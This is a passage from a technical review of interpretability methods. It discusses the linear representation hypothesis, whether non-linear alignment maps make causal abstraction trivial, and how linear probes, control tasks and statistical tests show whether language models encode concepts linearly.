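Chris Olah, whose earlier work with colleagues at Anthropic popularised the hypothesis, took a similar view in a 2024 note. Csordás and colleagues report that he argued that encoding concepts as directions was a more important part of the hypothesis than their being one-dimensional. On this view, a representation is linear if concepts combine by addition and become stronger by scaling. The weekday plane largely meets the first condition, since Gupta and colleagues found that context mostly shifts all seven days by the same amount. The onion also combines tokens by addition, but it does not meet the second condition. In an ordinary linear encoding, a larger vector for A means more of A, whereas in the onion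 it means that A came earlier in the sequence.

We can't infer from either version of the hypothesis whether a particular variable has its own subspace. The strong version is false if it covers every network, because onion representations are a counterexample. Lee and colleagues point out that a result for one feature doesn't carry over to other features or models, so evidence for the weak version doesn't settle the question either. A linear search may also fail because it looked for the wrong variable, as happened with the black and white discs in OthelloGPT.

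### The state of evidence in language models

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that there was no known example of a non-linear representation realising a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. They knew of the circles and the onion, but they described the circles as multi-dimensional linear features, and the onion was found in small recurrent networks trained on a single artificial task.

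Two of the 2026 studies further weaken the case for the circle. Feucht and colleagues isolated the relevant variables with linear subspaces, and Gupta and colleagues found little sign that the model uses the space between the days. Both studies concentrate on a few calendar concepts in models of modest size, and neither is a general search for non-linear variables.

Lee and colleagues' 2026 survey lists two other candidates: a spiral for the periodic table in LLaMA3 70B, and an encoding of the token "an" in GPT2-Large that depends on closeness to central points. The survey classifies encodings by shape, which does not establish whether a subspace swap would fail, because a spiral, like a helix, can have its own subspace.

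Csordás and colleagues think, but did not test, that onion-like encodings could also arise in large language models, which must represent an enormous number of features in relatively few dimensions. They also acknowledge that an onion suits only tasks that retrieve items in order or in reverse, because the network can't reach an inner layer without first removing the outer ones. A language model usually needs to look up whichever earlier word is relevant, and its attention heads can retrieve that word from the word's own position, so packing a whole sequence into one vector is less useful.

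A convincing counterexample in a language model would need the same kind of evidence as the onion representation. Linear swaps, including those that allow shearing, would have to fail at every reasonable block size but succeed on a comparable model known to encode the variable linearly. A specific non-linear edit would then have to work where the linear swaps failed, using a map restricted enough that it could not be made to work on just any network.

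## The view that linearity keeps an alignment informative

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue that an alignment is uninformative if the alignment map can be any invertible function, because such a map can align almost any network with any algorithm for its task. Linear maps avoid this problem, but some networks encode variables non-linearly, and linear maps may miss those variables. Once non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to decide how complicated they may be, which Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. This gives researchers a reason to use linear maps even if they doubt the linear representation hypothesis.

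### How an alignment map can do the network's work

The problem appears in a small circuit for hierarchical equality that Geiger and colleagues describe in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The circuit has two internal variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if the first two objects match and 0 if they differ. D₂ depends on all four objects and already holds the final answer, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The output copies D₂, and D₁ has no effect on it. The circuit has no variable for Right.

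An invertible map can still find the usual algorithm in it. Let Left be D₁, and let Right be 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This gives the correct value of Right on every input, because the answer is "yes" exactly when Left and Right agree. The map is invertible because we can recover D₂ by checking whether Left and Right are equal. Now take a base input in which both pairs match and a source input in which neither does, and swap Left:

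| | Left | Right | D₁ | D₂ (the output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base with the source's Left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output changes to "no", as the algorithm predicts, and every other swap works too. But D₂ was 1 in both the base and the source. The 0 came from the alignment map, which compared Left with Right when it converted the new coordinates back, a comparison the circuit never makes.

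### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists for a very large class of networks. Their theorem covers interchange interventions and has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always have different activation vectors.
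3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some activation vector at that layer makes the answer more probable than all the others.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. We can give each variable its own neuron, with earlier variables in earlier layers, and still have at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

If these hold, then every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network under some invertible map.

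The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Texts are finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they are countable. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely loses no information. Training could change this, and a function such as max(0, x) can destroy information. Some words may also be unreachable as outputs, because the last layer of a language model has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, but this seems to be rare in practice.

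### How the proof works

Consider one layer with three coordinates, for Left, Right and everything else. No information is lost, so every input has its own activation vector, and we can number the inputs. The proof chooses a map under which each coordinate on its own identifies the whole input. To keep the example simple, we can write the input's number in all three places:

base, input 7: (7, 7, 7)

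source, input 12: (12, 12, 12)

base with the source's Left: (12, 7, 7)

The value map for Left retrieves input 12 and computes whether its first two objects match. The value map for Right does the same for the last two objects of input 7. The maps can do this even if the network itself computed neither result.

To finish the run, the alignment map has to turn (12, 7, 7) back into an activation vector. No input produces this point naturally, so the map can send it to any vector that isn't already in use. The algorithm gives an answer for this combination of Left and Right, and by the third assumption some activation vector makes the network give the same answer. Since the network is continuous, all sufficiently close vectors also give that answer, so there are uncountably many suitable vectors. There are only countably many swaps, so an unused vector is always available.

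Without a swap, the map sends (7, 7, 7) back to the original vector and the network produces its original output, which is why the network has to solve the task. In a deeper network, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer, which works because later layers still contain everything that earlier swaps put in.

The resulting map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. It requires complete knowledge of the network's activations and how the later layers use them. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe it as extreme overfitting. The proof shows that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

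### Reversible networks as alignment maps

To see whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible residual network, or RevNet, a neural network that is invertible by design. In its basic form, each layer of a RevNet splits a vector into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁).

F and G can be ordinary neural networks and need not be invertible. We undo the layer by subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ to recover x₂, and then F(x₂) from y₁ to recover x₁. For example, if F is always 0 and G(y₁) = −y₁², the layer turns (a, b + a²) into (a, b), which no linear map can do. Adding layers or making F and G larger allows more complicated maps. Training is otherwise the same as in DAS.

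They first tried this on small networks for hierarchical equality, with three layers of 16 neurons. At every layer of the trained networks, a ten-layer RevNet almost perfectly aligned the algorithm that uses Left and Right. Rotations did much worse at the third layer. On networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about the task, the most complicated maps reached an IIA of over 0.80 in the first layer, compared with about 0.5 by chance.

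Even with a RevNet, the IIA stayed at about 0.5 for one algorithm, which carries the identity of the first object forward. The activations did contain this information, since Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million. A RevNet trained on only 1,000 swaps reached an IIA of over 0.99 on those swaps, but with 1.28 million it could not exceed 0.55 even on its training data. They conclude that the RevNet lacked the capacity for such a complicated map.

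Distances between activation vectors suggest why the map would have to be so complicated. In the first layer, the closest vectors for inputs with the same values of Left and Right were about 0.0006 apart, while the closest vectors for inputs with different values were about 0.011 apart. The trained network had placed the inputs that it treats alike very close together, and a map that recovers the first object has to separate them again.

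### Language models that cannot do the task

The second set of experiments used indirect object identification, a common test for language models. A sentence introduces two people, and then one of them gives something to the other. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then answers with the other name.

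Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They swapped half the dimensions at the middle layer. Only the two larger models ever learned the task. With random weights, however, all four models reached an IIA of 1.00 or very close to it under a RevNet. The algorithm also aligned with the trained 31M and 70M models, although their IIA was lower than with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activation vectors of these small models come to point in similar directions, which makes the information harder to extract.

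Training these maps was sometimes erratic. For the random 31M model, the error hardly moved for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly. When they repeated the tests on five versions of the 410M model trained from different random starting weights, they found no good alignment for one version that had learned the task. They think the map was badly trained in this case. If so, a low score with a non-linear map is no more conclusive than a low score with a rotation.

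The results for random models look absurd, and a simple check would have exposed them. When the source sentence has the names in the same order as the base sentence, the swap leaves the algorithm's variable unchanged, so the answer should stay the same. Without a swap, a random model can only guess between the two names, but after one it is almost always right, so the map must be correcting its answers. A researcher who first required the network to solve the task would have ruled out random models before looking for an algorithm in them.

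That rule doesn't help with the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The danger in that case is that the map will lead researchers to attribute the wrong algorithm to the network.

### Two algorithms for the same task

To study this danger, we need networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues made some, using a task with three pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. One algorithm, which they call And-Or-And, computes whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two pairs both match, then checks whether either result is true. The other, And-Or, computes whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does, then checks whether both results are true.

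They trained one network on swaps from And-Or-And, so that two blocks of 12 neurons in its second layer had to act as that algorithm's variables. They trained another in the same way on And-Or. Both networks were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. Then they froze the networks and looked for both algorithms in each. The second layer gave these IIAs:

| Network trained to use | Alignment map | And-Or-And | And-Or |
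|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Linear | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | about 1.00 | nearly 1.00 |
| And-Or | Linear | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |
| And-Or | RevNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This experiment is the best evidence that linearity keeps an alignment informative. Linear maps identified the algorithm each network had been trained to use, while the RevNets found both algorithms in both networks. But the experiment favours linear maps, because training had put the variables into separate neurons, where even the identity map could find them.

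### Whether learned maps generalise

If a non-linear map is only a lookup table, it should fail on inputs that are not in the table. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task. In the main experiment, the training and test sets could share names but not sentences, and the learned maps worked on the new sentences. When the two sets shared no names either, even complicated maps could no longer align the random 410M model with the algorithm.

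In their discussion, Sutter and colleagues present this as a general failure of the learned map. But their appendix reports that on the trained 410M model, the RevNet still aligned perfectly with new names, and the linear map still did reasonably well. A demanding test of generalisation can therefore distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that has not, even when the map is non-linear.

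Testing an alignment on new inputs may not distinguish one algorithm from another. In the tasks with pairs, the test objects were new random vectors that had not been used to train the maps. The RevNets still found And-Or in the network trained to use And-Or-And, and vice versa. Objects from a different distribution might have exposed the mismatch, but a researcher would have to guess in advance which differences matter.

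### Whether an arbitrary map shows a real implementation

The theorem belongs to a family of triviality arguments in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) attacked the view that a physical system implements a computation whenever we can match its sequence of states to the computation's, because almost anything would then implement almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts that correspond to the computation's parts and affect one another in the same way. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is a stronger triviality argument, because the same conclusion follows even when these causal relations are preserved.

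Geiger and colleagues do not think this refutes their theory. They accept that a network implements an algorithm relative to whatever class of maps we allow, even an unrestricted one, because in their view causal explanation is about control. If a map exists, every intervention on the algorithm has a corresponding operation on the network with the matching effect, and we can change one variable while leaving the others alone.

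These operations can be strange. In the circuit above, setting Left to "differ" requires both holding D₁ at 0 and replacing the mechanism of D₂ with one that depends only on the last two objects. Geiger and colleagues therefore take the dispute to be about which operations can be used to establish an implementation. They consider allowing only operations on natural parts of the system, or on parts that represent something by an independent standard, but they do not think control alone can justify either restriction.

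In their view, such an implementation may lack explanatory value. We rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already observed. If we say that a child compares pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by computing Left and Right, we expect her to manage pairs of arrows too. An algorithm supports such predictions only if the network itself encodes new inputs in the same variables, and a map that is foreign to the way the network works gives us no reason to expect that. As evidence that simpler maps help, Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find a model's variables and could then better predict how the model would handle variants of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two others might use Turkish lira instead of dollars.

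Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps, even with many-layered reversible networks. This is true only of the algorithm that carries the first object forward, so the complexity of the maps is a weaker defence than Geiger and colleagues suggest.

Sutter and colleagues say that an alignment is vacuous if the map is unrestricted, while Geiger and colleagues say that such an alignment is a true claim of implementation that may explain very little. Both groups conclude that a researcher who wants to understand a network has to restrict the map, so they disagree less than it first appears. Geiger and colleagues think the right restriction depends on what we want to predict and may differ between brains and artificial networks.

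### Two reasons for using linear maps

One reason for using linear maps is that networks encode their variables linearly. The other is that a linear map is too weak to perform the network's computation itself. These reasons are easy to confuse because both support the same method, but a researcher can accept the second without the first.

The circuit with D₁ and D₂ shows what a linear map cannot do. Let the output be "yes" whenever D₂ is positive. After any linear swap, D₂ is the sum of a number that depends only on the source and a number that depends only on the base. Call the source's number s₊ if its Left is "match" and s₋ if it is "differ". Call the base's number b₊ or b₋ according to its Right. To agree with the algorithm, a swap of Left would need

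s₊ + b₊ > 0 and s₋ + b₋ > 0, but s₊ + b₋ < 0 and s₋ + b₊ < 0.

The first two sums and the last two add up to the same total, which cannot be both positive and negative, so no linear map can align the circuit with the algorithm. If the circuit had further layers that compared Left with Right, a linear swap could succeed, but then the network itself would be doing the comparison.

The two reasons for using linear maps lead to different conclusions when a search fails. If we are confident that the variable has a linear encoding, and the search was thorough, a low IIA is evidence that the network doesn't use the variable at that layer. If we chose linear maps only because they are weak, a low IIA is much less informative, since the network may encode the variable nonlinearly. A high IIA is informative in either case. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think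 that the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. The weakness of linear maps is a reason to try them first in both situations.

Even a linear map can have enough free parameters to memorise a small set of examples. The activation vectors of Pythia-410M have 1,024 dimensions, so choosing a block of half that size means fitting 512 × 512 = 262,144 free parameters. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes reached an IIA above the network's own accuracy, and they suggest that the maps may have learned part of the task. Another possible explanation is that a swap sometimes corrects an error, as in Alpaca's price comparisons, though a large excess over the network's accuracy would be harder to explain this way.

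### How a linear map can still mislead

*Parasite Features* (2026) presents evidence that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a variable the researcher has proposed. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. This risk grows when the map can do more than rotate, but rotations fail to recover meaningful representations in tasks that need a more expressive map.

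A shear alone can create a false link of this kind. Suppose a layer encodes gender and number along perpendicular directions, with −1 for masculine and singular and 1 for feminine and plural. If the new coordinates are "gender" and "number minus gender", a masculine singular base is at (−1, 0). Swapping in only the gender coordinate from a feminine source moves it to (1, 0). Number is the sum of the two coordinates, so it rises from −1 to 1 and the verb becomes plural.

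The same thing happens whenever the base and source differ in gender. A feminine source makes the verb plural and a masculine source makes it singular, whatever the base's number. A test that used only such pairs would give an IIA of 1.00 to an algorithm in which gender determines number. Pairs with the same gender would expose the error, because the swap would then change nothing and the verb would keep the base's number. A researcher who replaces a rotation with a general linear map to separate overlapping directions therefore needs to choose test pairs more carefully.

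### Other constraints on the map

The most obvious alternative to linearity is a limit on the size of a non-linear map, but the choice of limit can decide the result. Sutter and colleagues also trained networks on the task with three pairs without steering them towards either algorithm. And-Or scored higher with linear maps, especially in the later layers, where the IIA for And-Or-And was close to 0.5. With a one-layer RevNet, And-Or-And aligned almost perfectly even at a hidden size of 4, while And-Or never reached a perfect score in the second layer at any size they tried. With a ten-layer RevNet, both algorithms scored almost perfectly everywhere.

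Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that these networks first encoded And-Or-And simply and later shifted to a non-linear encoding. If they are right, the linear maps favoured the wrong algorithm, but nobody knows which algorithm these networks use. Researchers who train probes have argued over the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy without settling it.

Another approach is to restrict how a map may mix the blocks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* separates the claim that a network and an algorithm agree under matching interventions from the claim that each variable has a particular place in the network. An invertible change of coordinates can preserve the agreement without showing where any variable is. A map that changes the coordinates within each block separately is harmless, however non-linear it is, because swapping the transformed block has exactly the same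 effect as swapping the original one. The map for the circuit gained its power by mixing D₁ into the coordinate for Right, and the lookup table in the proof goes further by writing the whole input into every coordinate. Limiting non-linear mixing between blocks would therefore address the problem more directly than banning all non-linear maps.

A third possibility is to limit how far a map may stretch the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation with one linear map that reads from the activations and another that writes back to them, and neither may make any vector longer. For a single variable, let w be the vector that reads it and d the vector that writes it. If reading a value straight after writing it must return the same value, then w · d = 1. Since neither vector can be longer than 1, they must be the same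 unit vector, so the swap must be orthogonal. The false link between gender and number breaks the limit because it writes along both directions at once, with a vector of length 1.41. The general linear map that correctly separates two variables whose directions meet at 60 degrees also breaks it, but with a vector of length only 1.15. A slightly looser limit would therefore allow this map and still exclude the false link.

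The same idea could apply to non-linear maps. To recover the first object in the equality network, a map would have to magnify differences of less than a thousandth until they could control the output. A limit on stretching would rule this out, but it would also rule out any variable that the network actually stores at a very small scale, such as the later tokens in an onion representation.

For encodings like the onion, a researcher can instead specify a non-linear edit before running the search. The edit that Csordás and colleagues used can locate a non-linear encoding, but it cannot compare two tokens or look up an answer, so it is too weak to solve most tasks by itself. However, the researcher has to guess the form of the encoding first.

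## Whether reading a concept with a linear probe shows that it is linearly encoded

Before using linear maps to search for an alignment, a researcher would want some evidence that the variables are linearly encoded. The easiest way to get this evidence is with a linear probe, which needs only recorded activations and labels, without any interventions or a hypothesis about the algorithm.

### How a probe works

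Suppose we want to know whether a layer encodes the truth of a statement. We run the network on statements that we know to be true or false, record the activation vector h for each one, and train a probe that computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b).

Here w contains one weight for each neuron, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Gradient descent adjusts w and b to make the correct labels more probable, without changing the network. A concept with many values, such as part of speech, needs a weight vector for each value, and a numerical concept needs a linear regression.

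We then score the probe on examples outside its training set. This is essential even for a linear probe, because on a layer with 1,024 dimensions it has enough weights to fit any labels for up to 1,025 typical activation vectors. The usual scores are accuracy and AUROC, which is the probability that a random true statement gets a higher p than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

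Lee and colleagues define a linear representation in terms of a linear probe. For a given model, layer, concept and source of data, the concept has a linear representation if some choice of the probe's weights and constants keeps its average error below a chosen tolerance ε. They call this a claim about formation. A claim about use is that later computation relies on the encoding. A probe tests only formation, because it never changes what the network does. For example, a layer might carry a word's grammatical gender because the word's identity implies it, and the probe would succeed even if nothing later in the network depended on gender.

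The definition also doesn't require the weights to be unique. When two groups of activation vectors lie far apart, we can tilt the boundary between them in many ways without misclassifying anything, and each tilt gives a different w. A perfect score therefore doesn't identify the concept's direction.

### Memorisation and control tasks

Testing a probe on new sentences doesn't rule out memorisation if the sentences contain words from its training data. A part-of-speech probe can do well by memorising that words such as "dog" are nouns, even if the network never encodes nouns as a category.

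To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

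| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate, but the non-linear one memorises far more. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a non-linear probe did slightly better on the control (93.0) than on the real task (92.3). Smaller hidden layers, less training data and a penalty on large weights each made some probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

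Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, which would help a probe with both tasks.

This explanation exposes a weakness in the measure. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a language model supplies the labels itself in response to a prompt. This method scored 74.48% on a control task of the same kind, which by the usual reasoning made it the least selective method in the paper, although other tests there had indicated the opposite. The paper argues that a representation may contain the information needed to predict even random labels. A high control score may mean that the probe is powerful, or that word identity is easy to read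 from the layer. Low selectivity therefore doesn't settle whether the real concept is encoded, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes.

For numerical concepts, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) trains the probe ten times on randomly permuted target values as a control, then reports the fraction by which the real error is smaller than the average control error. If the probe located cities with an error of 500 km and the average control error were 2,000 km, the reduction would be 1 − 500/2,000 = 0.75.

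### How much effort a probe needs

A probe's final accuracy doesn't measure how hard it was to learn to predict the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty as the length of a message. Alice has the activations and labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message length must also account for the probe.

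An online code is one way to include the effort of learning the probe in the message length. Alice sends the first labels without a probe, she and the receiver train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next batch. They retrain as more labels arrive. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the probe eventually gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, so that each label takes about 0.15 bits to send. If the probe reaches this level after 100 labels sent at one bit each, the whole message takes about 237 bits. If it needs 600 labels, the message takes about 661 bits, though the final probe is just as good. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes the main alternative, a variational code, which instead adds a penalty for how far the probe's weights have moved from a prior distribution.

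Code length combines accuracy and effort in one number, but researchers can also report them separately. Pimentel and colleagues proposed measuring the trade-off between accuracy and complexity in a 2020 paper on "Pareto probing". The table above shows part of this trade-off. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 lowers its accuracy by 0.2 points, so predicting part of speech takes very little of the probe's capacity.

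### Correlated concepts and new data

Selectivity and code length can't be used to identify which concept a probe is reading. If 90% of the true statements in a dataset contain no negation and 90% of the false ones do, a probe that detects negation will classify statements as true or false with 90% accuracy. A comparison with shuffled labels won't reveal this, because shuffling removes the labels' correlation with negation as well as with truth.

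In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, distinguishes prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for factual recall. The first comparison used mathematics problems and trivia questions, but prompt length alone separated them with about 96.5% accuracy. Nabi then matched lengths more closely across 400 prompts from four datasets, after which length alone separated the two groups with 65% accuracy. Linear probes reached 99.75%, and a control with random labels stayed at chance, but a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 96%. The probes could be detecting the vocabulary of mathematics, so Nabi claims only that the two groups of prompts are separable.

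Holding a suspected correlate fixed tests whether a probe relies on it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among vectors at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes did better than the control. Position can't explain these differences, though something else that varies among vectors at the same position still could.

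Testing the probe on new data may reveal a correlate that nobody thought of. The probe that reads negation would fall from 90% to 50% on statements where negation and truth are unrelated, and to 10% where the correlation reverses. But a probe can also fail on new data for other reasons. The concept's name may refer to two different things. Lee and colleagues point out that "gender" means pairs such as "king" and "queen" in one study and stereotypes about nurses in another. The new texts may also shift all the activations by the same amount, so that the constant b is wrong while w still separates the groups. Refitting only b on a few new examples would distinguish this shift from a wrong direction.

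### Comparing linear and non-linear probes

When a non-linear probe reads a concept much better than a linear one, the reason is sometimes that the encoding is non-linear. In the earlier encoding (a, b + a²), a is −1, 0 or 1 and b is 0 or 1. The point for a = 0 and b = 1 lies halfway between two points with b = 0, so no straight line separates the values of b. If all six points are equally common, the best linear probe gets five of them right, or 83%, while a non-linear probe can get all six.

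But a non-linear probe can also compute a concept that the network hasn't computed. Suppose a layer merely copies two inputs, each 0 or 1, and we want to know whether it encodes Left, which records whether they match. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, while a non-linear probe can get all four by comparing the inputs itself. The 25-point gap in accuracy shows that Left isn't linearly readable, but the layer has no encoding of Left beyond the inputs, so it would be misleading to say that the layer encodes Left non-linearly.

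A nonlinear probe's extra accuracy over a linear one may also come from memorisation, as Hewitt and Liang's control scores show, or from the choice of labels, as when discs in OthelloGPT are labelled black or white. A gap between the probes is a reason to check control tasks first and then try other ways to define the concept.

The result is also ambiguous when a non-linear probe does no better than a linear one. It shows that linear boundaries are enough to separate a concept's values, which is a weaker claim than that the values lie along a line. For example, if the seven weekdays are arranged on a circle, each day is the farthest out in its own direction, so a linear classifier with one weight vector for each day can identify them all perfectly. A non-linear probe can't improve on that, even though no single direction represents the day of the week.

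Noisy labels can also hide a gap between linear and non-linear probes. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) probes several image encoders for human-labeled factors in photographs, and non-linear probes improved on linear ones by only 0.01 to 0.03 for every encoder. The paper draws no conclusions from this about differences between encoders, because inconsistent human labels cap every probe's score. If annotators mislabel 10% of the images at random, no probe can be expected to exceed 90%, so a non-linear probe can be expected to beat a linear probe that scores 88% by at most two points.

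### Statistical tests

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) treated linear encoding as a statistical hypothesis in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. They proved that, under assumptions about how the data arise, a trained classifier recovers the underlying factors up to a linear map. They then tested two networks that classify photographs, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16. For each factor that human annotators had marked, such as texture or brightness, they trained linear classifiers on the second-to-last layer, using ten random samples with equal numbers of positive and negative images.

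They used a t-test to compare the accuracies with a null hypothesis of 50%. They report a significance level of 0.05/85, or about 0.0006, to allow for the number of tests. (The main text has 0.05/17.5, perhaps a misprint for 17 × 5.) Most factors passed, but some, including whether the image was unusually dark or bright, could also be read from untrained networks or from the pixels themselves.

Their results on artificial images show why that baseline matters. In one dataset, a linear readout of an object's horizontal position had a correlation of 0.92 with the true value when it used the pixels and 0.99 when it used the trained network. In another, the correlation for an object's angle rose from 0.04 to 0.93. Only the second result is strong evidence that the network turned a factor into a linear form, because a linear readout of the pixels already predicted position well.

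Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested the stricter claim that the vector for a sentence is roughly a sum of vectors for its concepts. They used 2,458 sentences with labels for 47 concepts, such as a location or a film genre. They first measured the highest correlation between linear combinations of the labels and linear combinations of the sentence vectors. In a second test, they averaged the vectors of sentences with the same combination of concepts, left out the average for one combination, and estimated a vector for each concept from the other averages. They then added the vectors for the concepts in the omitted combination and compared the sum with the omitted average.

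Shuffling the pairing of labels and sentence vectors 100 times simulated the null hypothesis that the two are unrelated. For SBERT, a model that produces sentence vectors, the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.776, compared with 0.487 after shuffling. The correct combination was among the five closest to the prediction 59% of the time, compared with 4% after shuffling. The first statistic was also better than its shuffled baseline for SBERT, and all these differences had p < 0.01.

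Without the shuffled baseline, the cosines would be misleading. An untrained BERT model had a cosine of 0.9884, far above SBERT's, but shuffling gave 0.9882 because the model's sentence vectors all point in nearly the same direction. The baseline also complicates Guo and colleagues' conclusion that additive structure weakens in SBERT's last layer. The cosine falls there from 0.94 to 0.78, but the shuffled cosine falls more, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage over chance is largest in that layer. Retrieval of the correct combination does decline slightly, from 62% to 59%.

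Rejecting either null hypothesis shows that the activations carry some linearly accessible information about the labels. It doesn't show that the encoding is linear, because many non-linear encodings would pass too. The linear probe for b in (a, b + a²) is right 83% of the time, so with enough examples a test would reject 50% accuracy at any chosen confidence level. Untrained networks can also pass, because their inputs already contain related words or pixels. In Guo and colleagues' test, the correct combination was among the five closest 44% of the time for the untrained BERT model, compared with 48% after two million training steps.

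Lee and colleagues object that such tests need an assumption about what activations would look like without linear representations, and no obvious assumption exists, since random structure is only one alternative. A more useful test would take as its null hypothesis that the error of the best linear readout exceeds the tolerance ε, and reject it only if the error on new data is clearly below ε. Rejecting it would support formation in Lee and colleagues' sense, for that model, layer, concept and data. Guo and colleagues' remaining errors would also need an explanation. They may reflect interactions between concepts, but an incomplete list of concepts would produce errors too.

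### Why the best probe can point away from the concept

Even when a concept has a single consistent direction, the weights of an excellent probe may point somewhere else. Suppose that two neurons encode a concept y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability:

h₁ = y + 3n + m

h₂ = n

Here n and m are independent noise, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Changing y from −1 to 1 adds 2 to the first neuron and nothing to the second, so the concept's displacement lies along v = (1, 0). The second neuron on its own contains no information about y.

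A probe that uses only the first neuron must cope with the large noise term 3n, and it is right just 62% of the time. The second neuron reveals n, so a better probe can subtract it:

h₁ − 3h₂ = y + m.

This probe is right 84% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible here. Its weights are w = (1, −3), which point 72 degrees away from v, and the weight with the largest absolute value is on the neuron that doesn't encode the concept.

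In general, if the noise is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ for both values of the concept, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹v. They point along the displacement when the noise is equally strong in every direction, but otherwise they give less weight to noisier directions. Averaging the activations for each value of y and taking the difference would give (2, 0), which lies along the displacement. The difference between means therefore estimates how the activations change with the concept, while the probe estimates how best to detect it. The difference between means will also include any other concepts that differ between the two groups.

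The distinction matters when we use the weights to change an activation. Changing y from −1 to 1 raises the probe's output by 2. Adding 0.2w = (0.2, −0.6) to the activation raises the output by the same amount, but most of that edit goes into the second neuron. A later layer that uses n for something else would then receive the wrong value.

### Displacements and weights under a change of coordinates

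As noted earlier, an invertible change of coordinates h′ = Ah turns a displacement v into Av but a probe's weights w into A⁻ᵀw. The probe then gives the same output as before, since

(A⁻ᵀw) · (Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w · h.

If we replace the first coordinate of the two neurons above with h₁ − 3h₂ and keep h₂ as the second, the displacement is still (1, 0), but the probe's weights change from (1, −3) to (1, 0). The cosine between the displacement and the weights rises from 0.32 to 1, although the activations carry the same information and the probe makes the same predictions.

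Yao and colleagues use this difference to classify common measurements by the changes of coordinates under which they keep their meaning.

| Permitted change of coordinates | Quantities that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Rank, whether one subspace contains another |
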